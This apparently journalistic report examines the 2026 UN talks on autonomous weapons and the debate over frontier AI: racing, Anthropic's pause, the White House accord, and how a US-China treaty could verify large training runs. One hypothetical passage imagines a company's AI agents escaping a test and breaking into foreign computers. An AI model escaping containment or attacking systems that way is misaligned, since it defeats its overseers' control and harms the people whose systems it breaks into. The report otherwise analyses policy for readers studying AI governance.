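The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates in September 2026 that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. By that definition, a ship's defensive gun seems to count. He also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group, so a drone that finds its own targets among, say, all tanks in an area is autonomous, while one that officers send against a particular formation they have already picked out apparently isn't.

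### What armies are using

Most attack drones in Ukraine still have a pilot, who watches through the drone's camera and chooses the target. Both armies jam radio signals, so many drones lose contact with the pilot in the last stretch of the flight. Some drones carry software that keeps them on course for a target the pilot has already marked. These drones don't choose their targets, but software that can follow a truck is close to software that can look for one. Other drones are steered through a long fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control until impact. Both armies use both methods, so jamming has not forced them to remove the pilot.

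Attacks in which the machine chose the target are much harder to document. Activists say that drones able to do this have appeared in select instances in conflict zones but have not been widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists have more reason to exaggerate the use of these weapons than to play it down, which makes their account of limited use somewhat more credible. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where the weapons' use has caused alarm, but describes no particular attack.

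In June 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross called autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. Two months later, its president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans on their own, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Both statements can be true if the weapons used so far have mostly attacked radars, missiles and vehicles, but even that is uncertain. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters. It said these drones could attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that any of them had attacked that way.

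Better evidence of whether a drone chose its own target may never emerge, because the wreckage looks the same as that of a remotely piloted drone. The proof would be in the software and mission records, which the army that launched the drone has little reason to publish.

### Forbidding some and regulating the rest

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework to which governments have attached five protocols on particular weapons so far, including the one on blinding lasers. The parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. They held three informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

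Most supporters of new rules favor an approach that the Red Cross recommended in 2021. Governments would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and regulate the rest to keep them under human control, as Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* sets out. A weapon counts as unpredictable if its operator cannot foresee the result of using it, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

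In 2022, the United States and five of its allies proposed "principles and good practices". Fourteen states, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft protocol in 2023 (included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The parties to the CCW then told the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let both camps keep negotiating. The group met formally for 30 days on this task between 2024 and 2026.

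The draft of December 2025 would have forbidden any autonomous weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For other autonomous weapons, states were supposed to restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A commander might, for example, send a drone to attack only radars, in one valley, for one hour. The weapon could not change its mission significantly without a person's approval, and someone had to be able to switch it off in time, unless it could disable itself. The draft did not include the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people, although it advised states to use the weapons only against military objects.

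By September 2026 more than 70 states considered such a text a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted a weaker version on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, Brazil complained that the adopted text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and no longer recognized the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). But the text did contain the first definition in the talks that both the United States and Russia accepted.

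### The case for binding rules and the case for existing law

Nobody in the talks disputes that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Supporters of a treaty argue that whoever launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit cannot do either. They also object morally to letting a machine decide to kill someone, which an expert at the Red Cross described as reducing human life to data and algorithms. Austria warned that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and many advocates want limits soon, before the weapons become too common to regulate.

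Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war, and wants each state to decide for itself how people should control them. The United States prefers voluntary measures. Its delegation said the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply, perhaps in specialized subgroups, and suggested that states exchange information about their own practice. India asked for rules that would not impede research or stigmatize the technology, and said that countries "inhabit different security realities". This reflects the familiar fear of being the only one to hold back. A country that expects to fight an enemy that jams signals and builds drones would suffer more from a mistaken decision about restrictions than New Zealand would.

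Russia's claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm may be right for some of them, since a machine doesn't panic or seek revenge. But this is mostly an argument against banning all autonomous weapons, and the proposal to forbid some and regulate others would leave an accurate, predictable weapon legal. The claim is a stronger objection to the proposed ban on targeting people, which would rule out even a weapon that reliably attacked only soldiers.

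The opponents rely on existing law. If that law already forbids the worst of these weapons, they should lose nothing from a treaty that repeats the ban, yet someone insisted on weakening that passage in September. Turkey gave the clearest explanation of why a state might object. It never joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the relevant rules, and it didn't want anyone to treat the new text as proof that those rules bind every state. The United States has not joined that protocol either. Turkey also opposed any step towards a binding treaty and any duty to share source code or training data.

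### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). An "instrument" need not be binding, so the vote overstates support for a treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules when the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but JURIST notes that this includes states that were only open to negotiating.

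The convention's parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. Russia began by objecting to the rules of procedure, and some formal meetings had to be cancelled. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting and described it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | What the text proposed |
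|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

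Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold takes a side in this dispute, and much of the bargaining happened behind closed doors, but news reports agree on the main objectors and the result. The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The parties will decide that by consensus too.

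*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". That is defensible, since the experts now have to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But each concession by the majority led only to a request for another, because Russia lost nothing by waiting. States that disliked the treaty less openly could rely on Russia to refuse.

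Unanimity among 128 governments is hard to reach even without a determined opponent. If each had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, and they decided independently, all of them would accept it only 28 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Governments don't decide independently, and in this case at least three had made their opposition clear.

A ban is still possible under the consensus rule. The same convention produced the blinding-laser protocol by consensus in 1995, a month after the Pentagon changed its position. Its most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind by war, dates from 2003. Consensus makes the result depend on the least willing state, but any agreement has the support of the main military powers.

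### Routes around the veto

Supporters can continue talks in Geneva until 2028 and hope that Russia and the United States change their minds. Panama has also pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. A single country could then no longer block the talks, but it could probably still block the result, because the article requires a conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus.

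The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the text. A group of willing states could also negotiate on their own, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions after disappointing talks in the CCW. Løvold thinks states now have to move outside the CCW, and The Express Tribune reports that some former military officials also want states to be ready to do so.

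Many of the states needed for a treaty outside the convention are reluctant to pursue one. South Africa wants negotiations on autonomous weapons but warned in September against moving them out of the convention, and South Korea and India also oppose competing forums. Singapore also hopes for binding rules, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons. An outside treaty would very likely lack the United States, Russia and Israel, and probably Turkey.

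Supporters can answer that the landmine treaty reduced production and trade even among countries that never joined. A similar treaty could keep its members from buying autonomous weapons, discourage companies from selling them, and press governments outside it to explain their position. It would also set rules for the hundred or so states that want them, without waiting for Russia to agree. But it would do little to protect a member facing an army that used the weapons freely, and five countries that border Russia left the landmine treaty for a similar reason.

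Compliance with limits on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than compliance with the mine ban, which campaigners can monitor themselves. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that identified banned missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Nobody has an equivalent test for what software will do. A government could also keep its piloted drones, comply fully in peacetime, and load different software onto them when a war began. Finland, by contrast, has to manufacture mines again before it can lay them.

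Records that let investigators reconstruct how a weapon came to strike a target would be a partial remedy, at least for past attacks. Brazil and Mexico wanted stronger provisions on such traceability in the September text.

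## Frontier AI: pressure to race and proposals to slow or stop

The Geneva talks concern weapons, but the wider dispute over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is mostly about products that companies sell to the public. The same model can summarize a contract, help design a drug and look for weak points in the software of a foreign power grid. A government that wants these models for its economy also gets their ability to look for such weak points, and so do its rivals.

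### Racing to win

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Three months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). The same month, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The American think tank NIPP (2026) treats his speech as a turning point in policy. President Trump has since resisted calls to slow down because he thinks doing so would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026).

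The best argument for racing is that AI may help build better AI. AI systems already write much of the code at the leading companies. If they also took over most of the research, a country a few months ahead might extend its lead each month, and a rival could not catch up by copying last year's model. Coming second would then be far worse than it was for the navies that got dreadnoughts a few years late.

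The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for this position, though, because its scientists raced to beat a German bomb programme that hardly existed, and their lead lasted four years.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

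A ban on development is the strictest kind of prohibition, but governments may find it easier to accept because nobody has superintelligence yet. The ban on blinding lasers had the same advantage. However, armies expected little from those lasers, whereas some governments and companies expect superintelligence to be the most valuable technology ever made.

The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how anyone would enforce the ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a much more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100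 chips, and governments would stop research into more efficient training.

The ceiling is about one-twentieth of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The drafters set it so low because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. People could keep using existing models, as they kept their refrigerators after governments banned CFCs, but companies would lose the business of making better models. The drafters acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

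### Six weeks at Anthropic

Some AI companies also want to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, to improve security and alignment, the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

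In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week training delay. Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, around 6 per cent of the length of the delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers are still working and its competitors are still training. If several companies are at about the same level, the first dangerous model may come from one that did not pause.

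Anthropic is risking less than Britain did in 1908, when it tried and failed to slow the naval race by example. A six-week pause is a small part of the time it takes to develop a model, and the company can resume when it likes.

According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does too, and he considers a joint pause worth trying for even though he rates its chances as "very low". This is an assurance problem, while Trump's objection is closer to a prisoner's dilemma because he wants to keep the American lead whatever China does. An inspection scheme might satisfy Amodei, but it would do little to persuade Trump unless he came to see the race as dangerous.

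### The White House accord

Governments can take a course between racing and stopping by promoting the use of AI while checking the models. The Trump administration relies on the companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord's name is misleading, because Trump ordered the federal government that day to use "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI in general.

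In the one-page accord, the companies promise four layers of checks on their frontier models: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Trump called the promises "morally binding", but Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that they are voluntary. The accord sets no penalty for breaking them and refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

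An audit deters cheating only if cheaters lose something when they are caught. A company that skipped these checks might embarrass itself, but it would also release its product sooner, and investors are pressing for speed. The day before the signing, Reuters reported on Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

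Unlike rival states, the six companies are subject to the same government. Congress could require the four checks by law and fine violators, and complying would then put no company at a disadvantage to an American competitor. The accord is therefore weak mainly because the administration chose to make it voluntary, and only partly because competition made anything stronger impossible.

Other governments rely less on promises. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. China has required companies to submit public chatbots for a security assessment since 2023. In August 2025 it also set a target for AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent adoption by 2027. Nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda argue in podcast notes for their *The Limits of the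 AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A government can adopt domestic rules without trusting a rival, but those rules do not address its fear of what the rival is building.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

If Trump means what he says about China catching up, the United States is racing, because it would be more willing to slow down if China stopped advancing. Amodei's condition for a pause also suggests a race.

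American companies would be in a hurry even without China, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing for the same customers, and when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google rushed to respond. Some of them also have an interest in making Americans worry about China. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, draws on a Wired report about Build American AI, a group that promoted AI and stoked fears of China. The group has links to a political fund whose donors include a co-founder of OpenAI. The Chinese government has its own interest in persuading Americans that there is nothing to fear, but the original reporting came from an American magazine. Companies that gain from fear of China are in much the same position as the US Air Force during the missile gap, when it stood to gain from fear of the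 Soviet Union.

China's official plans emphasize spreading AI through the economy more than reaching superintelligence first. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, but accept that military uses of AI could produce one.

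The American lead in AI appears to be a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, gives a range of six to 12 months without naming a source. He also puts China's own production of AI computing power at about 4 per cent of America's, and says that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that it smuggles in or rents abroad. Comparisons of released models may understate the gap, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

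A few months can mean a large difference in ability. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), which METR published in November, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long, and one a year behind, about a tenth as long. Such a gap could be decisive in an attack on computer networks, but it would matter much less to a factory that has yet to adopt last year's model.

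Methods spread quickly too. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. Companies can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper China Daily accused Americans of distilling Chinese models.

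Fast copying weakens the case both for racing and for pausing unilaterally, because the winner may keep its prize for only a few months. Dasdan adds that even today's leaders cannot be sure of winning, so they too might prefer an agreement to a race. Whether they would depends on how much they value winning and how much they fear an accident, and he acknowledges that he has not estimated either.

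Some American officials and analysts want to widen the US lead over China before they negotiate. According to Mahmood, they would close loopholes in the chip export limits and extend the lead to as much as two years, hoping China would then accept a deal before the terms got worse. At METR's pace, a two-year lead would mean a hundredfold difference in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Widening the lead first has some support in theory. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to race is strongest when two states are nearly level, and some of the work in Hatz's review also finds closely matched rivals especially dangerous.

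But China would see the lead growing and could respond long before it reached two years. China might also refuse to sign anything that made its position permanent, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan. Mahmood argues that past treaties on strategic arms succeeded only between equals, or when the weaker side had decided it could not win. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a partial exception, since the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles. But both countries could keep testing underground, so the treaty did not take away the American lead.

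### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment on AI that the two governments have made to each other, though it does not provide for inspections. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that a conference of Nobel laureates and other experts called in July 2026 for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations.

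Baeza Garcia reported in July, in *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* (2026), that the two governments would hold AI talks in September. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the US left export controls on chips out of the proposal, and China had not said by the next day whether it accepted.

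An alert system would not make either country slow down. It could still be useful if, for example, a company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, and Chinese officials had to decide within hours whether China was under attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for similar reasons in June 1963, two months before they signed the test ban.

NIPP thinks that arms control is the wrong model for AI. It argues that in policy statements in July 2025, both governments mistakenly treated AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors can count and cap, when the real competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. The criticism fits the American statement poorly, since that document was called *Winning the Race* and was largely about building data centres and removing regulations. NIPP is right that nobody can count AI models like missiles, but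 governments can count chips, which NIPP includes in its own list of what matters.

### Makers, materials and customers

The comparison with nuclear weapons is worth testing one difference at a time, because officials already use it to justify both racing and treaties.

Only governments have built nuclear weapons, while private companies build frontier AI. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval, and Gibbons compares this with the power of company heads such as Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman to release a model that could eventually help others harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning against leaving such decisions to one person, but notes that a missile does its damage directly, while the harm from a model comes later, when people misuse it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*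 that the leading AI companies can now change global security faster than governments can design rules.

Private ownership complicates a treaty, because diplomats would be bargaining over factories and secrets that their governments don't own. It does not rule one out, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already covers thousands of private plants. There are also few companies at the AI frontier, although many more can copy or adapt what they make.

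Nuclear weapons and AI differ more in their materials. A bomb requires kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. A trained model is a file, and one with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as strong as that project's would leave rival AI teams close behind. He therefore rejects plans to put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, since the leading team would have little time to do it.

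Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because frontier companies need tens of thousands of advanced ones and only a few factories in the world can make them. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and controls on chips do nothing about a model that someone has already published. In one of the more hopeful studies in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues that governments could make checks on AI about as manageable as nuclear ones if they focused on chips and developed the methods in advance.

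The difference that most complicates a ban on AI is that people already use it every day. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A tradition of non-use, like the one for nuclear weapons, can't develop for a technology this widely used. A norm would have to forbid particular uses, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, which offers peaceful technology in exchange for inspections, would have to apply to almost every large company.

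Dasdan compares AI with earlier weapons in eight respects. The table gives his ratings for nuclear weapons and AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, mainly military | Extreme, both military and economic |
| Overlap of military and economic motives | Mainly military, with a civil power industry | Almost complete |
| Separating civil from military use | Partly possible | Not possible |
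| Checking | Inspectors can follow materials | Software is hard to observe; large computing sites are partly visible |
| Effect on reputation | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time available | Decades passed before a broad treaty | Possibly much less |

He concludes that AI is a worse candidate for agreement on most of the eight. He makes clear that these are his own judgements. Counting them exaggerates the result, because the first three rows all depend largely on AI being useful to both businesses and armies. The rating for substitutes also depends on what governments would ban. A ban on AI would leave people with nothing comparable, whereas a ban on only larger training runs would let them keep using today's models, which already do a great deal.

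Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and warnings as well as examples to copy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state holds back from a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. The attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites give some reason to doubt this idea, because they left outsiders knowing less about both programmes. A government that expected sabotage would probably bury its data centres and keep spare copies of its models.

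### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley describes what an agreement between the United States and China might require. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would forbid undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. Neither would have to stop or slow down, but each would have warning of what the other was doing, the kind of warning that might have prevented the missile gap.

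Monitors would count the operations performed by certain kinds of chip. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, while one of 10,000 would need more than nine months. Monitors could therefore concentrate on the largest sites, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling.

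National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the owners of large clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A technical office run jointly by both countries would receive selected reports on chip use and compare them with lists of who owns which chips. If the figures didn't match, the office could ask to visit, under rules limiting what its staff could see. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Other countries that host chips would have to cooperate, because otherwise a company could train its model there.

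Even these records could reveal sensitive information. Monitors might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. From this they could work out how fast a country could gather computing power for an emergency, where its supply was weakest and which sites did secret military work. A series of harmless-looking totals could show how often a company ran experiments. An analyst could combine these totals with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and store the data until a better AI system could study it.

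Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is monitoring equipment that separates the answer to one question, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, from everything else. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Cryptography may help by letting a chip prove how much work it has done without revealing what the work was. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that such protection would hold up against a hostile government with its own spies. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also considers verification through proofs, along with approaches based on oversight and on infrastructure. It describes the methods as varying in maturity and needing more testing.

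Even with perfect monitoring equipment, some doubts would remain about a limit on training computation. Four companies could each do a quarter of a training run and combine the results while staying under the limit. Better training methods would also make the limit less effective. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth as many in two years, and its developer would not have to declare it. Companies can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which requires no new training run.

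Timing may be the most serious practical problem. If a training run takes 29 days and the technical office needs 30 to investigate a suspicion, the country will have its model, and copies of it, before anyone can object. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that escalate from closer inspection to loss of market access.

He expects the problems to make one another worse. A country that fears spying will hand over less data, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Politicians in the other country will use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which will increase the fear of spying. To slow this cycle, he proposes that the two countries test the equipment together before they take up negotiating positions, with experts from both sides trying to cheat it.

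Daley's scheme depends on each country preferring to be warned of the other's progress over being able to surprise it. He thinks that is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. If the United States believed that a large lead would be permanent, it would have no reason to tell China how close it was. Warning could also backfire between rivals that are still racing. A declared training run twice the size of any before it would be hard evidence that the other side was pulling ahead, and officials who wanted a bigger programme at home would cite it.

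### Treaty talks and a 3.6-month doubling

METR's measure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. The table compares the doubling time METR reported with the length of some past negotiations.

| Agreement | Main talks | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 to February 1922 | 3 months | fewer than 1 |
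| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 to September 1987 | 9 months | 2 to 3 |
| First US–Soviet limits on strategic missiles | November 1969 to May 1972 | 30 months | 8 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | March 1985 to December 1987 | 33 months | 9 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 to August 1963 | 57 months | 16 |

Eight doublings would make the tasks about 250 times as long. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and it covers only software work, which is just part of what might make a model dangerous. But a limit drafted in the first month of such talks would probably be out of date by the time the negotiators signed it.

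How long the negotiations took also depended on how much governments wanted a deal. The test-ban talks lasted almost five years, but the final round took only ten days. Experts spent two decades designing the checks for the later ban on all nuclear tests, much of that time before governments were ready to negotiate. Joint tests of AI monitoring could likewise start now, without waiting for governments to be ready to negotiate, though Daley thinks they would have to run in much shorter cycles.

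Dasdan compares the time available to regulate AI with the decades between the first use of gas or nuclear weapons and the main treaties on them. He acknowledges that the intervals differ, because those treaties came after governments had seen the weapons used, whereas he thinks rules for the most powerful AI would have to be in place before anyone deployed it. The interval for AI would run from the first convincing evidence of danger to deployment, and he can only guess that it will be short.

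Negotiators could write an agreement that is easy to change. The Montreal Protocol's members, for example, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on its list without ratifying a new treaty. But they meet once a year, and at METR's pace, AI models would go through more than three doublings between meetings.
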